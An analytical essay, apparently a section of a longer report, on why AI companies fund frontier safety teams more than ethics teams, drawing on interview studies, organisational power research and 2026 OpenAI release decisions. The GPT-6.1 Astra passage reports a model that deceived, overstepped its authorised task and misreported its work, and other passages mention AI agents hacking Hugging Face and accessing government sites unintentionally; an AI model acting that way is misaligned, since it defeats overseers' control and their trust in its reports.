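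Informal access to executives can be very useful, but it depends on particular people, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found when it lost Ilya Sutskever. A formal review role doesn't in itself give staff the authority to stop a release. Google's two councils, for instance, assess and advise, while a separate forum approves model releases.

### From proposal to launch

Suppose a company plans a chatbot to advise people in debt, built on a new model that it is still training. Safety staff and ethics staff could both act at several points, though few companies are likely to involve both groups at every one.

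| Stage | What ethics staff can do | What frontier safety staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ask who might get bad advice, and whether to build it | Little, since their concern is the model |
| Training | Check the data for gaps and bias | Contain the model and test for dangerous abilities |
| Use inside the company | Try the chatbot with varied users | Check that the model stays within its instructions |
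| Tests before launch | Compare the advice given to different groups | Compare results with the company's thresholds |
| Launch decision | Advise, or report to a committee | Report whether the safeguards are good enough |
| After launch | Study complaints and patterns of use | Watch for misuse and unexpected behaviour |

Ethics staff can do most at the start of a project, when changes are easiest to make. For example, a chatbot trained mainly on examples from homeowners may advise tenants badly. The team can fix this early on by collecting better examples, but a month before launch the same fix would also require more training and a missed deadline. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when product teams consulted them early, but teams often came to them only after training a model.

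Frontier safety staff can act before a product exists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out controls for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after public release.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful behaviour) continues. Ideally these would be "safety cases", thorough arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration, so it is not yet a rule that lets safety staff halt training.

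### Why ethics staff rely on persuasion

Ali and colleagues give the fullest account of how ethics staff try to get products changed. One researcher did all 25 interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes each. The team also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Four interviewees refused to be recorded because they feared for their positions, and the published names are pseudonyms.

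Most interviewees found engineers and product managers friendly but lacked support from senior leaders. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team when an ethical issue got in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues identified three barriers that made this worse.

Launches took priority over everything else. Product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness test or a new dataset would need, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams told Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, that they had no time because they had to get to launch, though they were not hostile.

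The results of ethics work were also hard to measure, while product teams worked towards a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that slowing the product down would cost less money than the harm it prevented. He never saw evidence that concrete, and without it the company carried on as before.

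Frequent reorganisations were the third barrier. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Reorganisations probably disrupt the work of ethics staff more than most, because people without formal power depend on colleagues who know and trust them.

Interviewees found ways around these obstacles. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Her approach should work well when the harm is also a defect, as when a voice assistant can't understand some accents, but it helps much less when the harmful feature is profitable.

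Ali and colleagues explain these experiences with a concept from the study of organisations called decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what happens in practice. In one form, staff don't follow the policy, as when a company requires a fairness test and nobody runs it. In the other, they follow it but it has no effect, as when every team runs the test and files the result but no product changes. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to the second form, because its outcomes are hard to measure and much of the pressure for it comes from outside the company.

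Decoupling is a more useful idea here than ethics washing, because a company can be decoupled even if everyone in it is sincere. Siva, a director who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because it was well managed and such problems rarely arose. Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but product managers are the people such a team most needs to reach.

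When no procedure can stop a launch, somebody has to speak up, and that person takes the risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, left because he expected to be the one to discover a problem just before or after a launch, and he saw no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Colleagues' promotions depended on meeting deadlines and targets, so they had reason to resent anyone who caused a delay. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, said the people most committed to the work tended to come from marginalised groups. Some responses she got reminded her of white supremacist threads online, and she felt she had to reply diplomatically.

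Ali and colleagues could not check their interviewees' accounts against launch records, so the interviews are better evidence of how ethics staff work than of how often they fail. They also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said that clients had not carried out some of their recommendations, but most consultants could probably say the same.

### Has support for ethics staff improved?

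*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2020) predates the cuts at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft. Deng and colleagues cite it among studies in which some staff believed their work raised no ethical issues, companies had no coherent policy, and ethics jobs were insecure. Ethics staff were thus short of support before frontier safety teams began to grow.

Deng and colleagues' review covers 161 studies published up to August 2025. Nearly all of them mention a lack of organisational support, which is perhaps the review's most prominent finding. More than 120 report that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Many describe severe understaffing, especially of designers and policy specialists, while engineers who could have tested for fairness worked on the core models instead. Ethics staff usually had to fit into product teams' schedules,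 and in some studies they had time only for superficial tests. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups tended to give even less support than large companies.

Deng and colleagues cite eight studies, including Rakova's, in which people said that many of their colleagues had avoided the work and chosen projects with more resources. These are only eight of 161 studies, and the reports are second-hand, so nobody can say how common this is. If it is common, a shortage of resources could sustain itself, because a team that can't attract good people will have less to show when it next asks for money.

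The review also records progress. For one of the studies in it, Vaast went back in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which a change of sample can't explain. Other recent studies describe companies replacing voluntary guidelines with mandatory checklists and internal audits, and setting up committees to oversee the work. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation of how they evaluate models. Since managers reward what they count, this deals with part of the measurement problem that James faced, but it rewards recording a test rather than changing the product.

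Most of the review's authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had previously published studies that qualified for it, so they were partly assessing their own research. This is a reason for more caution about the reported progress than about the reported lack of support, which reflects poorly on employers. The progress is also compatible with decoupling, since a company can have a checklist, a committee and a well-informed workforce and still launch whatever it had planned.

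These studies mostly compare ethics work with product development, not with frontier safety. They show that ethics staff tend to lose out to the people building and selling AI, but not whether safety staff did better. Practitioners in these studies often won support by pointing to laws their company had to obey, particularly where a strong legal department already had the executives' attention. With a written rule that carries consequences, an employee doesn't have to win the same argument before every launch.

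### How a safety policy gives staff a say

Frontier safety frameworks provide such a rule for severe risks by committing the company to extra safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold. Someone must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough before release. A tester only has to show that the model has crossed the threshold, because the executives accepted that the danger matters when they adopted the policy. A fairness auditor who finds a gap between two groups usually has no such threshold to cite.

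On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, for its coming model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. A follow-up, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

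OpenAI then concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and released it anyway on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days, and that only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its most powerful cyber abilities.

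Crossing the highest threshold therefore led to more tests, stronger safeguards and staged access, and the model was on sale within four weeks of the first announcement. Some of these precautions may not be due to the policy. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Executives might have slowed down after that embarrassment even without a written threshold.

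The episode did bring safety work considerable resources. OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but Superalignment had struggled to get extra chips. These are different kinds of spending, since monitoring protects models that OpenAI wants to use and Superalignment wanted to do its own research. Still, a safeguard that a company needs before it can proceed is evidently easier to fund than research it can put off.

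A company that writes its own policy can also change it. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the threshold, and a revision could make the rules stricter or looser. The law partly limits this freedom. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework still governs OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires, and OpenAI could presumably drop those most easily.

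### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The decision followed concerns researchers had raised during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which carried a Reuters account of the Wall Street Journal's story.

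*OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back. If asked to fix one fault in a program, such a model might also rewrite other parts and then report that it had made only the fix.

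This is good evidence that safety staff's findings counted. The company gave up a launch only days before the month it was due, and its head of safety publicly explained why. It is less clear whether safety staff could have insisted. Jain may have had the power to block the release, or she may have made a recommendation that more senior executives accepted. Under OpenAI's July reorganisation, she reports to Mia Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. Outsiders could tell a veto from accepted advice only if safety staff and executives had disagreed, and there is no public sign that they did.

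OpenAI also had commercial reasons to agree. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. GPT-6 Astra had come out that month, so the company already had a strong model to sell. It had also recently disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in unintended ways. IANS notes that nothing connects those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra, but they made it a bad time to release a model with a tendency to overstep. Shelving an update in these conditions does a company much less commercial harm than holding back a flagship model while a rival launches one.

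The gap did not last long. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) noted that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month OpenAI also said its stricter safety requirements were slowing releases, which suggests the September decision was not a one-off.

In its two Astra decisions, OpenAI released the model that reached its highest published threshold for cyber capability and shelved the one whose behaviour it didn't trust. Jain's reasons concerned conduct, not a dangerous ability, so the capability threshold does not seem to have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can read OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability, but they know much less about how much deception it will accept. A limit that only the company can see gives its safety staff less protection, because executives can loosen it without outsiders noticing.

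### Have ethics staff stopped a release?

OpenAI's plan for an adult chatbot comes fairly close to a case of staff stopping a release. The company announced the feature in October 2025 for release that December, then delayed it while staff debated whether to go ahead. In March 2026 it halted the project indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*, which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

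Those are ethics questions, and OpenAI still had its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, at the time. But OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects, and announced that week that it would close its Sora video tool. A wish to focus on its main products could explain the decision at least as well, and it is unclear whether ethics staff's findings played any part. At Microsoft, by contrast, the Ethics and Society team put specific findings about an image generator in writing, and the company went ahead with the product.

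Ethics staff may well have stopped products that the public never heard about. They have the most influence at the proposal stage, when a team can drop an idea without announcing anything. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a problem whose solution was to leave AI out of a feature. The press covers a shelved ChatGPT model but not a feature that nobody built, so counting news stories would exaggerate the difference between safety and ethics staff.

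Some ethics staff can also seek to have a product refused through a formal process. A small minority of the interviewees worked at companies where every product team had to complete an impact assessment at the start. If the assessment showed a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Like a frontier safety framework, this process has a trigger, a required review and a decision. Most of the interviewees who had seen it liked it. Microsoft reviews sensitive uses in this way. Figures on how many uses it refused, and on whose findings it based those refusals, would show whether its ethics reviewers can stop a release or only give their views.

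## Why would an employer favour one group over the other?

Companies seldom say publicly why they fund one team and cut another, so outsiders mostly have to infer their motives from what happened. The explanation that fits the most cases is that employers support the staff they need to release and sell models. By 2026, that included many frontier safety staff but few ethics staff. OpenAI never needed its Superalignment team for this purpose, and the team lost support even though it worked on the most severe risks.

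### Research on power inside organisations

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) proposes that a department's power comes more from its place in the division of labour than from the person who runs it. A department gains power if it handles an uncertainty that causes problems for other departments, if nobody else can easily do its job, and if other departments' work depends on it. For example, a repair crew would be powerful in a factory where machines often break, only the crew can fix them, and production stops until they are fixed.

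Hickson later recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories because these all had the same simple departments. He thought the results were clear. Saunders (1990) reports in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* that a later test with 54 university administrators only partly supported a modified version of the theory.

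Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer studied a setting closer to an AI laboratory, the University of Illinois, in 1974. They expected departments to gain power by bringing in resources the university needed. Bell (1985) reproduces their design and results in *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action*. The heads of 29 departments rated every department's power, including their own, on an eight-point scale. To check the ratings, the researchers counted each department's seats on university committees. They then compared each department's power with what it contributed.

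| What the department contributed | Correlation with its rated power |
|---|---|
| Share of its faculty paid from outside funds | 0.76 |
| Outside funds received | 0.72 |
| National rank | 0.66 |
| Number of graduate students | 0.62 |
| Undergraduate teaching | 0.14 |

Squaring the correlations shows that a department's power shares about 52% of its variation with outside funds and about 2% with undergraduate teaching. Yet when the department heads ranked what mattered most to the university, they put undergraduate numbers above outside grants. Colleagues can therefore call work important even if it brings little power, and this may also be true of ethics work at a company that says ethics is everyone's responsibility.

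Salancik and Pfeffer also expected power to matter most in allocating scarce, badly needed resources. A department's rated power correlated at 0.58 with its share of graduate fellowships, the scarcest resource, and at 0.15 with its share of summer faculty fellowships, which were easier to get. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because departments that people thought powerful often had a good claim to the graduate fellowships anyway. The 0.58 correlation fell to 0.25 once the researchers controlled for objective criteria. Seats on the university's research board remained a strong predictor, but the board handed out some of the money itself.

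In a companion paper on 13 years of budgets, Pfeffer and Salancik found that a department's power predicted its share of general funds even after they allowed for its workload, national rank and number of faculty. Workload mattered too, though less for powerful departments.

*University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) found that such politics was clearest when money was short. According to Bell, it covered 30 units of the University of Minnesota. In good years, extra money mostly followed a unit's previous budget and workload. In lean years, the best predictor was whether the unit had an advisory board of outsiders.

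These correlations come from studies of single universities half a century ago, and the causation may also run the other way, because a department that is already powerful may find it easier to win grants. They can help researchers decide what to examine in an AI company, but they are weak evidence of how one works.

### What the theory implies for the two groups

The theory fits frontier safety testers well at a company that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Executives there don't know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, few people can find out, and the launch has to wait for the answer.

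Ethics staff also deal with uncertainty, such as the risk of a scandal, but launches depend on them less often. Microsoft and OpenAI have also argued that other employees can do this work, which in the theory's terms is a claim that their ethics specialists are replaceable. The companies may have been wrong, but a team's bargaining power depends on what its managers believe. It also depends on whether the team can solve the problems it finds. From a manager's point of view, an ethicist who reports a new kind of harm without a cheap remedy has added to the uncertainty.

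In *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, Astley and Zajac (1990) found that a unit's power came from its position in the organisation's overall workflow, not from the balance of dependence between pairs of units. Ethics staff often get on well with engineers, as Ali and colleagues found, but this doesn't make up for a weak position in the workflow, and they still can't change a launch date.

The theory fits the closures at OpenAI fairly well. Superalignment was preparing for systems that nobody had built, so no launch depended on it. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment did policy and explanatory work that a company can postpone or hand to others. Preparedness tested models that OpenAI wanted to sell, and its work continued even though it lost its single leader.

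The idea that employers favour staff who are hard to replace fits Google's responsibility team less well. Its weapons specialists were scarce and their tests mattered for release, but Google moved them away from the people building its models. Managers did refuse to let worried members transfer elsewhere, which suggests that Google considered them hard to replace. That may protect someone's job without giving them much influence.

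Once an employer has favoured a team, it is also easy to conclude that the team must have been the critical one. More specific explanations are easier to test because they make different predictions about which teams will grow.

| Explanation | Teams that should grow | Teams that should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research improves products | Those that make models more reliable or useful | Those that only report harm |
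| Safety results are easier to measure | Those with clear scores | Those whose results are slow or hard to count |
| Ethics staff object close to launch | Those doing long-term research | Those that can delay a product |
| Founders share safety staff's concerns | Frontier safety teams with a senior ally | Ethics teams, and any team whose ally leaves |
| Politics turned against work on discrimination | Frontier safety teams | Fairness teams, once the politics changed |

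### Usefulness to the product

Some safety research has been very good for business. Safety researchers such as Paul Christiano pioneered training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The method became a standard part of making chatbots helpful. Alignment staff at Anthropic and Google now help train the companies' main models, and they want much the same thing as a customer who needs an agent to stay within its instructions.

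This explanation accounts for Superalignment's trouble, because research on controlling future machines does little to improve current products. It also fits the treatment of some ethics staff, such as those Microsoft moved into design teams.

Usefulness to the product does not explain weapons testing well. Companies employ chemists for this work even though hardly any paying customer notices when a chatbot becomes worse at explaining nerve agents. Usefulness therefore explains which researchers do well within each group better than it explains the gap between the groups.

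### Measurement

Frontier safety researchers rely on automated scores more than ethics staff do. Executives can track these scores from one model to the next, so it seems natural that they would fund the safety researchers.

Fairness audits also produce precise numbers, but they usually lack a threshold that triggers action, and executives choose whether to set one. Frontier safety staff have such thresholds partly because executives already took severe risks seriously, so the thresholds result from executive support as much as they increase it.

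The results of frontier safety work are also hard to measure. Nobody can count the catastrophes a team has prevented, and Superalignment could not test its methods on the superhuman systems they were for. The lack of measurable results did not stop OpenAI from promising the team a fifth of its secured compute, although it may have made the later refusals easier. The Illinois study also gives reason to doubt that measurability explains which groups an employer favours, because undergraduate teaching is among the easiest things in a university to count, yet it brought departments almost no power.

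### Closeness to launch

Microsoft broke up its Ethics and Society team while executives were pressing staff to ship OpenAI's models. In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) wrote that it was easy to read the layoffs as the removal of "bothersome friction". He also gave a more ordinary reason: large technology companies were cutting staff, and jobs that looked redundant were obvious targets.

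Microsoft defended the closure by pointing to the staff it had added in its product teams and central office. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, partly agreed. She had visited Microsoft some years earlier and found that it had embedded ethical principles across the company, but she told Meyer that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. Microsoft seems to have wanted reviews that it could fit into the launch schedule, since it would have had little reason to keep reviewing products before release if it had only wanted to remove obstacles.

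Delays don't explain every case. Twitter's ethics team was best known for published research, and there is little sign that it delayed anything. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no product to hold up, but it did need some of the company's chips, which suggests that managers resent teams that claim scarce resources as well as teams that cause delays.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra should be a better test, because few objections threaten revenue more directly than one made just before a launch. If teams lose support because they are obstructive, OpenAI's safety staff should lose people or authority over the next year or so. If they don't, it will seem more likely that ethics staff suffered because executives found their particular objections easier to dismiss.

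### Sympathetic founders

Many of the people who run AI laboratories say they share the fears of frontier safety staff. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some founders have also led safety work, though they seldom join ethics teams. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led Superalignment, and Shane Legg leads Google DeepMind's council on extreme risks.

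This is probably the best explanation of why the teams existed before any law required them or any customer asked for them. It also explains the timing at OpenAI, where most of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's shortage of compute got worse after Sutskever fell out with Altman. But Altman had signed the statement too, and the team was still short of compute. An executive can sincerely worry about extinction and still favour the next product when allocating chips.

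Founders' sympathies also differ between companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, openly dismissed fears of extinction, but Meta still cut its ethics teams. Nothing in the accounts of the cuts at Meta, Twitter or Twitch suggests that the money went to frontier safety. Those companies decided they could do without ethics staff, rather than choosing frontier safety staff over them. At Anthropic, a co-founder hired the head of the ethics team and later became the team's senior manager, and the team grew. Support from company leaders can help either group, but frontier safety staff have had it more often.

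### Politics

Work on discrimination has become politically riskier in the United States. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order criticised a model for changing the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, and it also criticised the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. A company that sells to the government could still test whether its model treats people equally, but it has a reason not to publicise those tests.

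The hostility extends to regulation. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in 2026 that winning the AI race meant clearing hurdles put up by state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). He was attacking rules in general, so his remark is weak evidence about any company's fairness team.

The main problem with the political explanation is the dates. Meta, Microsoft and Twitch cut their teams in 2022 and 2023, and Google split up its reviewers in January 2024, all under President Biden, whose administration encouraged such work. In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, made voluntary commitments to his White House that covered research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team four months later. Twitter is the exception among the early cases, since Rumman Chowdhury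 partly blamed politics for the loss of her team there.

Politics may matter more for what happened afterwards. It could help explain why companies did not rebuild their fairness teams once their finances recovered, and why newer ethics jobs tend to concern people's relationships with chatbots. No executive has publicly cited politics as a reason, and a company whose main product is a chatbot might create those jobs anyway.

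### The White House commitments

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed the idea that organisations depend on outsiders for what they need to survive. An AI company needs customers, investors and the tolerance of governments. By this reasoning, the staff who deal with those outsiders' worries should gain influence, much as the Minnesota units with outside advisers did.

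On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An outside auditor should assess the controls independently, and a board committee should receive reports from the people responsible for the other three layers.

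Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates in December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

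The risks Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally. The list, which may not be complete, omits discrimination and harm to consumers. The commitments therefore mostly create work for frontier safety staff. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, laid off nearly all of Twitter's ethics team in 2022 and has now agreed to form a safety team.

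The agreement may not add many jobs. Several of the six companies already employ people who monitor models, and they could meet the deadline by renaming an existing group. The reports to the board could matter more, because they would let safety staff reach the board without going through the executives who want to launch. But the agreement is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's behaviour after the 2023 commitments is a reason not to expect too much.

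Still, the government has continued to press companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have also agreed to let the Commerce Department assess early versions of their models before release. Someone at each company has to prepare those models and answer the government's questions, and frontier safety staff are the obvious people to do it.

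None of this can explain what happened in 2022 or 2023. It is better evidence of why the gap might last.

### What the law requires on discrimination and consumer harm

The law on discrimination is much firmer than the accord. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination, and it can apply to a hiring test that screens out one group without a good business reason, even if nobody meant it to. Other federal laws cover lending and housing. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the commission's chairman helps lead the White House task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

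These laws prohibit certain conduct but don't generally require a company to employ an ethics team. The accord is voluntary, but it calls for a specific team, an auditor and a board committee, so it can do more to increase a group's headcount than a binding duty not to discriminate.

Much of the legal duty also falls on the companies that use a model rather than on its developer. A bank that uses a language model to help decide on loans has to obey the lending laws. New York City bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. That rule creates work for auditors and sellers of hiring software, but little for ethics staff at the company that trained the underlying model.

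The law has more effect inside a company when the company itself is the defendant. In June 2022 Meta settled a federal case over housing advertisements by agreeing to change, under court supervision, the system that determined who saw them. Around that time, its Responsible AI team was turning towards legal compliance. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have kept some fairness work going in a narrower form, though it did not save the team. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators can also use the expectation of new rules to get companies to build up their responsible AI staff before those rules take effect.

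In the United States, that expectation has weakened for discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination, although private plaintiffs and states can still sue. California, meanwhile, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that unfairly denies thousands of people a job interview would not meet that definition.

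Customer contracts could lead an AI company to value its ethics team more. A bank that is liable for biased lending has good reason to demand fairness tests from its supplier, and an ethics team that helped win the bank's business would bring in money, as the powerful departments at the University of Illinois did. Most such contracts are confidential, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

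Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, defended internal politics as one of the few ways to keep an organisation in line with its real circumstances. That defence is weaker when a company's products harm people it does not depend on. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, for example, is not the developer's customer, may never learn which model the employer used, and has no seat on an advisory board. The developer can respond accurately to everyone it depends on and still have little reason to employ someone who would notice the harm to her.

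## Did unequal treatment cause resentment or weaken cooperation?

Unequal treatment may have caused resentment between safety and ethics staff, but almost nobody who worked at these companies has said so publicly. Staff in both groups mostly complain about executives, deadlines and company policy. The angriest arguments between ethics and safety researchers have taken place in public, often between people who never worked at the same company. The two groups have done research together at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

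### What surveys and interviews cover

No published survey or interview study seems to cover both safety and ethics staff at a single employer. Bo and colleagues came closest with a study of both fields, but only one of their 17 interviewees worked in industry. An academic who researches governance told them that "the safety groups have money and presence". The remark was about the community around a conference on safe and ethical AI, so it shows a perceived gap between the fields but not resentment among colleagues at one company.

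Their survey suggests that researchers in the two fields may feel similarly short of resources. Participants rated how much various obstacles had held back their research on human subjects, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of funding averaged 2.1 among technical researchers and 2.2 among those who study AI in its social setting. Ratings for time, funding and access to participants did not differ significantly between the disciplines. However, the question covered only research on human subjects, and most of the sample worked in universities.

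Most studies of ethics work inside companies have not examined whether unequal treatment caused resentment or weakened cooperation. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) focused on how companies organise the work and left the emotional experiences of ethics staff to future research. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them about it. Watching two teams argue over a launch would reveal more about their relations than interviewing one of them afterwards.

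### Complaints about managers and about colleagues

An ethicist whose team loses funding might resent the executive who cut it or the safety researchers who kept theirs. Only resentment toward the safety researchers sets ethics and safety staff against each other, and it is rare in the public record.

| Person | Work | Main complaint | Aimed at | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Ethics, Google | Blocked her paper and forced her out | Managers | Workplace |
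| Margaret Mitchell | Ethics, Google | Companies bring in ethics last | Employers | Workplace |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Ethics, Twitter | Employers see ethics as a cost | Employers | Workplace |
| Meredith Whittaker | AI research, Google | Geoffrey Hinton did not support protesters | A colleague | Workplace |
| Meredith Whittaker | President of the Signal Foundation | Hinton's warnings distract from present harm | Hinton | Public dispute |
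| Jan Leike | Frontier safety, OpenAI | Products came before safety | Executives | Workplace |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Frontier safety, OpenAI | Lobbying staff influenced what researchers could publish | Other departments | Workplace |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy research, OpenAI | Weak accountability, too little done about inequality | The company | Workplace |

Two weeks after her departure became public, Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she was most worried about her team and the people supporting her. At a 2021 conference, Mitchell said companies treated ethics "like a policing force or a block to launch" (VentureBeat, 2021). She has since criticised the lack of diversity at AI companies, according to TIME. Chowdhury's explanations for losing her team at Twitter also concerned employers and politics. Gebru's attacks on the AI safety movement are part of a public dispute about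 ideas.

Frontier safety staff have made similar complaints about their employers. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), Leike criticized the company's priorities. Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what research was appropriate to publish, which had a "chilling effect" on work about AI's risks. Gebru had objected to Google's control over her paper four years earlier, so both ethics and safety staff have felt that their employers restricted awkward research.

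Whittaker comes closest to describing resentment of a colleague. She helped organise protests at Google against a military contract and left in 2019. She says the company pushed her out, while Google says she chose to leave. When Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to warn that AI might surpass people, Whittaker told Fast Company that she had seen no solidarity from him when she, Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). She had known him only slightly, and he did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

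Whittaker's complaint was about courage and recognition, not budgets, and Hinton was a famous researcher who did not belong to a frontier safety team. She said women, particularly Black women, had raised specific concerns early and been easy to ignore, while people listened once "the father" spoke. Her account suggests that unequal attention can cause resentment even when nobody is competing for money.

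In the same interview, Whittaker also disputed Hinton's claim that Gebru's concerns were less serious than his own. She said that present harms can be existential for the people who suffer them, and that machines overtaking humans would mainly threaten the position of powerful men like Hinton. They would probably have disagreed about this even if Google had given ethics and safety researchers equal budgets.

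Krueger, by contrast, saw the two sets of concerns as compatible. She resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Leike and Ilya Sutskever were leaving. She shared their concerns and added others, including the effects of AI on inequality, rights and the environment, according to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024). She also warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by encouraging them to fight each other, but she did not give an example of OpenAI doing this.

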